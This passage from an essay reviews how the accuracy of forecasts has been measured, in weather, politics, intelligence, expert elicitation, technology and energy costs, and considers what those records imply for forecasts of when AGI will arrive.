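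Checking these forecasts is simple. A forecaster gives the chance of rain for a given place and period, a rain gauge records what happened, and an analyst compares the forecast probabilities with how often it rained. In data from April 1967 to March 1968, more than 16,800 forecasts for the nearest period were off by an average of 3 percentage points, and forecasts for the third period ahead were off by 5. The meteorologist Allan Murphy credited the good results to the forecasters' growing experience with probabilities and to these being real forecasts made on the job.

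Skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another, even within weather forecasting. In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, Murphy and Winkler (1974) tested four forecasters in Denver with an average of 26 years' experience. Two gave temperature ranges that they thought had a 50% or 75% chance of being right, and the ranges were right about that often. The other two gave probabilities for ranges fixed at 5°F or 9°F wide, and their probabilities were much too high. With only two people in each group, the difference could be due to the forecasters or to the type of question. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) still concluded from several such programmes that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature.

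Most people are much worse at this. When researchers asked for ranges that had a 98% chance of containing the true value, between 20% and 50% of the true values fell outside them. Feedback seems to help. In a 1958 experiment, people judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and said how confident they were. Calibration error fell by an average of 48% among fourteen people who saw their own calibration curves after each of five sessions, and rose by 36% among six who didn't.

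Weather forecasters get feedback within a day or two, hundreds of times a year, and people rarely dispute rain gauge readings. But checking their forecasts still requires a definition of rain. Forecasters in Hartford, Connecticut, hadn't made clear whether they were counting traces of less than 0.01 inches. Their probabilities for twelve-hour periods were too low if traces counted, and their probabilities for six-hour periods were too high if traces didn't count.

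### Politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and published the results in 2005. There were about 28,000 predictions. (The Journal of Accountancy gives 82,361, probably because each prediction included three probabilities.)

Tetlock removed vagueness from predictions by giving experts a fixed set of answers. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of economic growth, which could be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10. Someone who expected "a slowdown" therefore had to say how likely growth was to fall into the lowest band. Fixed answers also made it harder to explain away a failed prediction. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, describe two common excuses, that the event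 almost happened and that it will still happen.

The University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* reports that the experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance, and usually less accurate than simple rules that extrapolated from past data. Experts who appeared most in the news tended to do worse than less famous colleagues. Experts who drew on many ideas, whom Tetlock called "foxes", did better than "hedgehogs", who relied on one big theory.

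The comparison with chance is a little unfair to the experts. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that hard questions with only a few possible answers make random guessing look good. Random guesses couldn't include absurd answers, such as economic growth of a million per cent, because the options excluded them. Easier questions might have shown how much the experts knew. But Caplan's objection doesn't explain why the experts did worse than the extrapolation rules on the same questions and options. That result is more damaging, because anyone can apply such a rule without paying an expert.

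The experts also had little reason to try hard. Tetlock had promised them anonymity to get them to take part, and no winner was publicly named. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started a tournament in which five research teams competed publicly for the best Brier scores on hundreds of questions about world events. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers.

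The project's best methods of combining forecasts gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. This figure makes the methods look better than they were, because each question was counted again every day it was open, including the last days, when the answer might have been obvious. Comparisons with other groups on the same questions are more informative. The project did 60% better than the simple average of untrained people working alone, and 40% better than the other teams.

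Training in probability improved accuracy by about 10%, and working in teams or prediction markets improved it by about another 10%. The largest gain, about 35%, came from a formula that combined many people's forecasts and then moved the result further from 50%. The project's forecasters showed about as little overconfidence as weather forecasters do.

Every year, the project put its most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams of superforecasters. Their results didn't get worse the following year, as they should have if the forecasters had mostly been lucky. This is good evidence of skill, though some of that skill may have come from working in the elite teams. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which used more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events, also found that forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent.

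AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that most of the project's questions were about events between a month and a year away, and that the organisers picked ones for which a sensible probability would be between 10% and 90%. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. It specified a place, a deadline and an outcome that people could count.

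A common objection is that such questions, like the AGI checklists, gain precision by leaving out what people care about. A government probably wants to know whether China is becoming more willing to fight, but the answer to the tournament's question might be "yes" because of a deadly brawl between two fishing crews, and would still be "no" after a dangerous naval standoff without deaths.

The 10% to 90% rule excludes even more questions. If a forecaster thought in 2012 that AGI had a 0.1% chance of arriving within a year, the question would have been unsuitable for the tournament. We can therefore learn little from its results about how well people estimate the chances of very unlikely events, or of events decades away. Tetlock tried to check much longer forecasts in a separate study.

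### Intelligence

Intelligence analysts have to write about whatever their government needs to know, so they can't be limited to clearly defined questions. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. The analysts' reports, dated March 2005 to December 2011, contained 3,881 judgements. About 60% were unconditional forecasts. Mandel and Barnes did not score the rest, which were conditional forecasts or explanations of events.

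In its internal copies, the division attached numbers to its forecasts, so there was no need to guess what the analysts had meant by words like "likely". It used a nine-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10, on which "very unlikely" might be marked 1/10 and "almost certain" 9/10. An analyst's manager reviewed the judgements, and the numbers didn't appear in the finished reports. About 16% of the forecasts had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might", which the division considered too imprecise.

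Two outside experts then judged the outcomes. Each took a separate set of forecasts, except for 50 that both judged, and they agreed on 90% of those. The outcome was unclear for about 20% of the numbered forecasts, usually because the wording was too loose or the forecast had only partly come true. Mandel and Barnes excluded these and a few others from the main results, which covered the remaining 1,514 forecasts.

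The Brier score was 0.074. It splits into

$$0.016 - 0.182 + 0.240 = 0.074$$

where the terms are miscalibration, discrimination and base-rate uncertainty. Giving the base rate every time would have scored 0.240. The analysts were on the right side of 50% for 94% of the forecasts, and the senior analysts had better discrimination than the junior ones.

One worry is that leaving out the unclear cases made the analysts look better. Mandel and Barnes tested this by giving those outcomes part marks of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and the Brier score rose to 0.090. The test is lenient, since a forecast of 75% gets a perfect score if the outcome is marked 0.75. A harsher assumption is that the analysts did no better on the 381 unclear cases than someone who said 50% every time. The score would then be about

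$$\frac{1514\times0.074+381\times0.25}{1895}\approx0.11$$

which is still much better than 0.240.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they thought likely happened even more often than they said, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. To correct this, Mandel and Barnes changed each stated probability $f$ to

$$t=\frac{f^a}{f^a+(1-f)^a}$$

which moves it further from 50% if $a$ is greater than 1. The best fit was $a=2.2$, which turns 75% into 92%. It cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2.

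Mandel and Barnes also tried a version of the correction that used only the nine points on the division's scale, which worked almost as well. But it turned every 9/10 into 10/10, which is dangerous under a logarithmic score. They fitted both corrections to the forecasts they were correcting, and warn other agencies not to copy the numbers without studying their own records first.

Tetlock's experts were overconfident, and his best forecasters' predictions explained only about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadian analysts' predictions. These percentages aren't a fair comparison of skill, because the analysts could choose what to forecast, while Tetlock's experts had to answer the questions he set. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts are more careful because they have to defend their judgements to managers and sceptical readers. The analysts were more underconfident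 on important topics, which fits this explanation.

A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 more forecasts. The 2,013 whose wording could be translated into probabilities were again well calibrated, with some underconfidence. The study found no support for the idea that the analysts had done well mainly because their topics were easy.

Translating words into numbers is riskier when outsiders do it without an agreed scale. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* discusses a study in which people read American intelligence reports and estimated the probabilities the reports implied. Their estimates correlated strongly with their own opinions about what would happen. Anyone who assigns a probability to an old statement about AGI could make the same mistake. The Canadian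 division avoided the problem by recording its numbers when it wrote the reports.

### Risk analysis

Experts sometimes estimate quantities that nobody will ever observe, such as the chance of a rare reactor accident or the dose at which a new chemical would poison people. In the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for such cases called the classical model. It tests experts on seed questions, which are questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The analyst then gives more weight to the estimates of experts who did well.

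Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe the procedure, in which an expert gives three values for each question. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the lowest value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. The lowest and highest values therefore form a 90% range.

Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, each answer ten seed questions. If they are well calibrated, about nine of the ten true values should fall inside each expert's ranges, with about half above the expert's middle values and half below.

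| Where the true value fell | Expected | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |

Ben's ranges missed five times, and a well-calibrated expert would miss that often only about 0.2% of the time. The calibration score uses all four rows. If $s_i$ is the share of true values in row $i$ and $p_i$ is the expected share, the analyst calculates

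$$2N\sum_i s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

for $N$ questions. The result is 1.5 for Ana and 12.3 for Ben. A standard statistical table (for the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom) converts this into the approximate chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly. Ana's calibration score is 0.68 and Ben's is 0.006.

An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges so wide that they were useless, so the model also gives an information score. Suppose a quantity could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 100. Ana's three values are 20, 45 and 75, and Ben's are 30, 45 and 60. If $r_i$ is the share of the plausible range that falls in row $i$, the score is

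$$\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

which is 0.30 for Ana and 0.80 for Ben. Assume that these are also their averages over all the questions. The analyst multiplies the two scores together:

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 98% |
| Ben | 0.006 | 0.80 | 0.005 | 2% |

Ben's narrow ranges can't make up for his poor calibration. The full model also sets a minimum calibration score, chosen to give the best combined result, and gives no weight to experts who score below it. The final estimate is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

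One application concerned the cost of invasive species that ships had brought to the Great Lakes. Nine experts estimated what fishing would have been like if the St Lawrence Seaway had never opened, which nobody can observe. They also answered 13 seed questions about quantities such as the weight of fish landed in 2006, before the official figures came out. The highest calibration score was 0.45 and the lowest was about two billionths. Only two of the nine experts received any weight. The combined estimates of those two had a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 when all nine counted equally.

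Experts often have poor calibration scores. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) collects 49 studies with 530 experts, about three quarters of whom had calibration scores below 0.05. Reputation isn't a good substitute for testing. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts rated one another, and the ratings matched the experts' experience and publications but not their performance.

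The seed questions have to be close to the real ones. General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, don't work, because experts answer them no better than other people and the results don't predict performance in their own field. Good seed questions take some effort to find. For example, experts on food poisoning were asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016 (the answer was 200).

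### Does weighting the experts help?

Any method that picks the best performers will look good on the questions it used to pick them. Cooke and colleagues therefore set the weights with 80% of a study's seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least this strong would be about 0.00002%.

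Performance weighting won on the product of the two scores because its ranges were much narrower, even though its calibration was worse. On the questions held back for testing, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Whether the narrower ranges are worth the worse calibration depends on the decision. An engineer mainly worried about missing a disaster might prefer the wider ranges that equal weighting gives.

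Cooke and colleagues also compared single best estimates. Averaging the experts' middle values gave errors 65% larger than the performance-weighted method did. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights gave errors only about 13% larger ($1.65/1.46\approx1.13$), in a comparison that includes the questions used to set the weights. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from asking experts for ranges.

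Critics have doubted whether an expert's performance is stable enough to justify unequal weights. With so few seed questions, the weights can change a lot depending on which questions the analysts hold back. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 splits. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0% to 100% across the splits. Cooke and colleagues accept that their test supports the general method but can't validate any particular set of weights.

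To test whether differences between experts were only luck, they shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts whose answers came from different people. If luck were the only cause, the real panel's average calibration should be above 95% of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies, but this happened in 20. Some experts are therefore better than others at judging their own uncertainty, at least on seed questions.

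There is less evidence about how well experts answer the real questions. Colson and Cooke report that analysts later learned the answers in only two of 45 early studies and in none of 33 more recent ones. This is hard to avoid, since people use the method when they can't get the answers. The case for weighting therefore depends on the assumption that experts who do well on seed questions also do well on the real ones.

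### Which conditions AGI forecasts meet

Surveys of AI researchers don't follow the classical model. Cooke and colleagues advise against sending a questionnaire to many experts and hoping enough reply, and people who run surveys about AGI dates usually don't test respondents on seed questions before counting their answers. Researchers could change these practices. A harder problem is that nobody may have predictive expertise if an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour, as Colson and Cooke note. The date of AGI depends partly on what investors and governments do.

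In the table, "needed" means that the method doesn't work without the condition.

| | Many cases | Fast outcomes | Agreed outcomes | Seed questions close to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | Needed | Needed, usually within days | Needed | Not needed |
| Political tournaments | Needed | Needed, usually within a year | Needed | Not needed |
| Scoring intelligence reports | Needed | Needed, within about a year | Needed, though some cases can be left out | Not needed |
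| Cooke's classical model | Needed for seed questions only | Needed for seed questions only | Needed for seed questions only | Needed |
| **Do forecasts of AGI's date meet the condition?** | No, AGI arrives at most once | No, many dates are decades away | Only if forecasters accept the same criteria and judge | Unknown; there are many AI questions, but they may not be close enough |

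## How old technology forecasts have been checked

Old technology forecasts resemble AGI forecasts more closely than rain forecasts do. People made them years or decades ahead, often in loose language and rarely with probabilities. Many of the deadlines have passed, and several researchers have graded the forecasts. The success rates they found range from below 10% to almost 90%, and much of that difference comes from the grading rules.

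### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel grade the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that eight experts independently rated each innovation on a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that came true, a 2 meant a good one that came true, a 3 meant not yet, and a 5 meant absurd. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that threshold.

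The best-rated forecasts included "pervasive business use of computers" and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than 50% in every other field. Albright attributes this to the fact that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. This is only mildly encouraging for AGI forecasts, because the best-rated predictions were about cheaper and wider use of machines that already existed.

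The rating scale combines two questions: whether a forecast came true and how impressive it was. If seven experts rate a forecast 2 and the eighth rates it 3, the average is 2.125 and the forecast counts as inaccurate. If four experts call it remarkable and the other four think it hasn't happened yet, the average is exactly 2 and it counts as accurate. Muehlhauser doubts that the averaging changed the overall result much, but a vote on whether each forecast had come true would have been cleaner.

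Kahn and Wiener also left a clue about their confidence. They wrote that for each innovation someone responsible could argue "a great likelihood" of success by 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90% to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90% to 95% of the list to come true. A second list in the book supports him. It contains 25 "less likely" possibilities, which the authors rated as even bets "give or take a factor of five", or between 17% and 83%. The innovations on the main list should therefore all have been above 83%. If Kahn and Wiener gave each one a 90% chance, their Brier score was

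$$0.45\times0.01+0.55\times0.81=0.45$$

compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Even if "a great likelihood" meant only 65%, the score would be 0.29. There is some doubt about whether they meant the list as a forecast at all, since the book disclaims any attempt to predict particular aspects of the future. If they did, they were badly overconfident.

### Which methods and horizons did best

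Expertise may not help much in forecasting technology. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific field made no difference. Predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

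Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine possible influences on accuracy and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts based on numerical data were the most accurate overall and the best at predicting when something would happen. Forecasts made by asking experts had the largest share of predicted events that eventually happened. Events were as likely to happen earlier than predicted as later.

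Nobody assigned the forecasting methods to topics at random, so the experts may have been asked about more plausible events. It would therefore go too far to conclude that AI researchers should be trusted on whether AGI will arrive but not on when.

Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon, on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 would succeed if the event came between 2007 and 2013. By this rule, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, even though the rule gave them more years of leeway.

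A low success rate under this rule doesn't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated. Take forecaster A from the earlier example, who thinks the chance of AGI is the same every year. If A is perfectly calibrated and gives a median date $m$ years away, the chance that the event falls within the window is

$$0.5^{0.7}-0.5^{1.3}\approx0.21$$

whatever $m$ is. A would therefore fail about four times in five. The 14% for long forecasts is lower than that, but not by nearly as much as it first appears.

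The paper belongs to a larger project for the US Department of Defense. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the project's 2012 report. For that report, analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 of them specific enough to assess, and could verify 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a theoretical random guess. However, the analysts couldn't build a model to predict which forecasts would succeed, so a forecast's method and horizon leave most of the variation in success unexplained.

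Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, finds the comparison with random guessing unconvincing. Unlike Tetlock's political questions, an open-ended claim about a future technology has no fixed set of answers, so nobody knows how often random guessing would succeed. He commissioned a follow-up on longer horizons, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts*, which set out to verify at least 400 forecasts of ten years or more. Muehlhauser found its results hard to learn from too, partly because so many of the forecasts were vague.

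### Weapons for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favourable result. The two men, who held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists made 637 assessments in total, with each scientist covering only the fields they knew. They counted a technology as available if a finished system anywhere in the world had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally, and they could give partial marks.

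The average score was 0.76. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information did best. Those on sensing, communication and electronic warfare scored 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those on weapons, vehicles and protection.

Several choices make the 0.76 hard to interpret. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, so "it is possible, if research goes well, that X will be available" became "X will be available". Hedged forecasts were therefore scored as if they had been certain. Some statements also seem too easy. One, from a 1996 report, is that a cruise missile will be stealthy, but the US Air Force had had such a missile since the early 1990s. The original wording may have been more demanding. The study also counts only technologies that somebody predicted, so failing to foresee an important weapon doesn't lower the score. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation.

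They also report that 89% of the statements pointed to promising areas of research. This figure is of little use for judging forecasts, because almost any subject of military interest would count as promising.

For comparison, Kott and Perconti cite a 1981 exercise on the future of mental health care. Participants considered 18 scenarios and expected nine to happen and nine not to. Thirty years later, 13 of these judgements were right. Random guessing would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time.

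| Study | Forecasts graded | Years ahead | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 | Average rating of 2 or lower | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Published technology forecasts | Up to 10 | Close to the predicted year | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Published technology forecasts | 11 or more | Close to the predicted year | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | 20–30 | Ready by 2020, with part marks | 76% |
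| 1981 mental health exercise | 18 scenarios | 30 | Happened or not, as expected | 72% |

The last two success rates are far higher than the 14%, but they come from easier tests. If a weapon forecast for 2020 were ready in 2003, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, while Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the weapon came too early. The forecasts also covered different subjects, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the scoring rule.

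### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

The most debated study graded predictions by three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history. A common objection was that nobody can foresee events so far ahead, so he commissioned the study from Arb Research, a consultancy. He chose these writers because they thought a lot about future technology but were famous for their stories rather than the accuracy of their predictions.

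Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes how Arb searched about a third of the three writers' non-fiction and had contractors mark each prediction as right, wrong, or in a third category for ambiguous predictions and near misses. His figures cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

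| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out the ambiguous | Right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky checked predictions by three novelists and called their overall record "fine". Asimov's impressed him, including a 1964 prediction that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. He thought Clarke's were solid and Heinlein's poor. The novelists were making casual remarks, and people forecasting AI today put in far more work, so he thinks AI forecasts deserve at least as much attention.

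Dan Luu, a software engineer, came to a much harsher view after grading well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia. Of those with enough precise predictions to score, the most accurate was right 10% of the time, Kurzweil 7%, and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%.

Karnofsky and Luu graded different people, and they also scored near misses differently. Karnofsky leaves them out of his percentages, while Luu counts them as misses. Under Luu's rule, Asimov would score between 35% and 44%, depending on how many of his 14 doubtful cases were near misses rather than truly ambiguous.

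A bigger disagreement is about what counts as a prediction. Arb marked as right a passage that asks whether computers would make professional sport too predictable to be interesting. Luu considers the passage just a string of questions that no event could prove wrong. He would also reject statements that something "may well" happen or that an existing trend will grow somewhat. Arb had marked many such statements as right, so removing them would lower the three writers' scores. Luu accepts that they would still have done much better than the futurists he graded.

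Only 25 of the 458 predictions met Arb's strictest conditions, which required a prediction to be about technology, have a definite date and be difficult for its time. Eleven of these were right, seven were wrong and seven were doubtful. That is a respectable record, but the sample is small.

Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can say anything about the distant future that is both surprising and true, and these results suggest that they sometimes can. Luu asks whether anyone should rely on a futurist's next prediction, and a record of 10% correct is a good reason not to. He also notes that Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be the dull ones, so boldness doesn't excuse the misses. Luu's strict grading is safer for measuring calibration, but he graded alone, and a second strict grader might well have reached different totals.

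Neither man's figures show whether the forecasters were well calibrated. Karnofsky chose not to ask Arb to estimate how confident the writers were, because he considers self-awareness separate from insight.

### Grading when the answer is known

Everyone who grades an old forecast knows how history turned out, and this affects their judgment of how difficult the forecast was as well as whether it came true. Arb had to rate the difficulty of each prediction on a scale from common knowledge to "prescient". Clarke predicted in 1964 that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their location. It is very hard for anyone who has owned a mobile phone to say how strange that idea was at the time. Arb first rated it difficult enough for the strictest group and later lowered the rating, and Karnofsky disagreed with the change.

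A better way to measure difficulty would be to compare the forecast with what other people expected at the time. Muehlhauser suggests using a poll of educated people taken when the forecast was made, or a simple extension of the existing trend. Few such polls exist for old forecasts, and many of the technologies had no trend to extend.

Graders also have to decide whether a technology only needed to be possible or had to be widely used. One 1964 forecast was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. As Muehlhauser points out, the forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Kahn and Wiener's list mixes the two standards, since computers had to be pervasive in business while hibernation only had to work. Kott and Perconti graded whether a technology was ready, because armies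 often don't buy a weapon until they need it. That is reasonable for weapons, but it treats a single experimental system the same as one issued to every soldier.

The forecasts that get graded aren't a fair sample. A prediction is more likely to be published and kept if it is striking or its author is famous. Graders then discard the vague ones. Kott and Perconti excluded entire books for this reason, including some they thought prescient. The remaining forecasts come from people willing to be specific, who may be better informed than their colleagues or just more reckless.

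The usual remedy for biased grading is to have several people grade independently. Albright's panel agreed closely about satellite broadcasts but very little about "new techniques for keeping physically fit", so disagreement can at least help identify forecasts that are too vague to use. Kott and Perconti had between four and ten assessments of each statement. When these conflicted, they adopted the prevailing view rather than the average, giving extra weight to whoever knew the field best. This may have improved the verdicts, but it also gave Kott and Perconti some influence over them.

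Simple percentages can make graders seem to agree more than they do. Suppose two graders each mark 80% of statements as true. Even if they marked at random, they would agree on $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of them. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the remaining gap they close. If they actually agree on 84%, then

$$\kappa=\frac{0.84-0.68}{1-0.68}=0.5$$

where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kott and Perconti describe the agreement among their graders as high but don't give a figure.

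Language models can make it easier to get a second opinion. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had an OpenAI model extract and grade the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. Ten of the predictions it extracted matched Arb's, and it gave seven of them the same grade. The model was generally harsher, and Spicer adjusted his instructions to bring it closer to Arb, so the agreement is partly a result of those adjustments. On different runs, the model found between 12 and 17 predictions in the same article, and a success rate can't be very precise when the number of predictions is uncertain.

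Arb offered readers $5 for each cell of its spreadsheet that it changed because of their corrections. For the follow-up Muehlhauser commissioned, the researchers publicly registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to adjust the method to suit the results.

Blind grading can hide the forecaster's name and the other graders' marks, but graders still know what happened over the past fifty years. Even independent graders share this hindsight, so high agreement among them may only mean that they are all making the same mistake. The only complete solution is for forecasters to write down the grading rule and their probabilities when they make the forecast.

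### Energy costs

Forecasts of energy costs come closest to that ideal, because researchers have asked experts for probability ranges for the future cost of particular technologies, and actual costs are published regularly. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checks such ranges against actual 2019 costs for six technologies. It also tests ranges from simple statistical models that used only data from before each forecast.

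The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges, which were too narrow. The models' middle estimates were also closer. Almost all the errors, by both experts and models, came from costs falling further than predicted.

One kind of model assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. The other uses Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage every time the total amount ever produced doubles. If production grows from $x_0$ to $x$, the cost changes from $c_0$ to

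$$c=c_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-w}$$

where a larger $w$ means faster learning. Suppose each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. After three doublings the cost is 51% of its starting value, and after five it is 33%. An expert who understood the technology perfectly but expected three doublings instead of five would therefore forecast a cost more than 50% too high. Meng and colleagues think something like this happened, because government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector.

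The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts. The researchers gave the models only old data, but they chose which models to use after seeing decades of falling costs. The results for six technologies in one year are also far from six independent tests, because the same climate policies affected many of them.

Wind experts made the same kind of error over a shorter period. In a 2015 survey, they expected costs to fall by 24% to 30% by 2030. Wiser and colleagues (2021) report in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs by 2050* that costs fell far faster over the next five years than the experts had predicted. When the researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the experts' cost forecasts for 2050 were about half what they had been in 2015.

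Analysts can give a cost forecast a precise score as well as judge it right or wrong. For a 90% range, a standard proper score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, and lower is better. Suppose one expert gives a range of 4 to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and another gives 2 to 10 cents. If the cost turns out to be 5 cents, the first expert scores 4 and the second 8. If it turns out to be 3 cents, the first scores $4+20\times1=24$ and the second still scores 8. The score is better for narrow ranges but penalizes overconfidence, and analysts can average it over many technologies, countries and years.

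Even a cost per kilowatt-hour depends on conventions. A solar plant might cost $1,000 per kilowatt to build and produce 1,752 kilowatt-hours a year for each kilowatt. If repaying the investment takes 8% of the building cost each year, the electricity costs 4.6 cents per kilowatt-hour before running costs. At 5%, it costs 2.9 cents. Analysts may disagree about the right rate, but they can easily convert each other's figures, and a forecast can specify the rate in advance.

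General intelligence has no unit that works like this. The ten-ability score proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues looks similar, but its total depends on weighting each ability equally, and someone who thinks memory matters more than mathematics can recalculate it. Someone who defines AGI by the share of jobs that AI can do can't convert the score into that share, because the two measure different things. Forecasts of either figure can still be checked for accuracy, but an accurate forecast of one wouldn't settle whether the forecaster was right about AGI.

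## Whether a short-range record says anything about AGI forecasts

People often trust an AGI forecast more if the forecaster has been accurate on other questions, such as elections or benchmark scores. This assumes that both kinds of forecast depend on the same skill, and that the skill carries over to AI, to forecasts over much longer periods and to vague questions.

Most of the Good Judgment Project's questions were about events less than a year away, while the LEAP experts' median forecast for AGI was 2050, 24 years away at the time.

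### From one year to twenty-five

In a 2019 survey, Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be, and mostly found reasons why it is hard to tell. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, had little incentive to be accurate and often had no plan for checking the results. Grading could also go wrong. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be employed in 1990, and the true figure was 58.5%. The graders in Mullins's study marked the forecast as wrong because employment had already reached 55% in 1985.

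In Tetlock's early research, political experts were only slightly less accurate on longer-range forecasts, although the research has a reputation for showing that accuracy falls towards chance within five years. According to Muehlhauser's notes on Open Philanthropy's website, the experts' probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points for forecasts of one or two years, and by about 16 points for longer ones, mostly of three to five years. The experts predicted about 16% of the variation in outcomes in the shorter forecasts and 13% in the longer ones.

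The Good Judgment Project's results vary more with the forecaster. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were on the right side of 50% roughly as often as chance would predict. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and about as well as they did four months before closing. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with a slow decline in accuracy over longer periods, but a year is still much shorter than 24 years.

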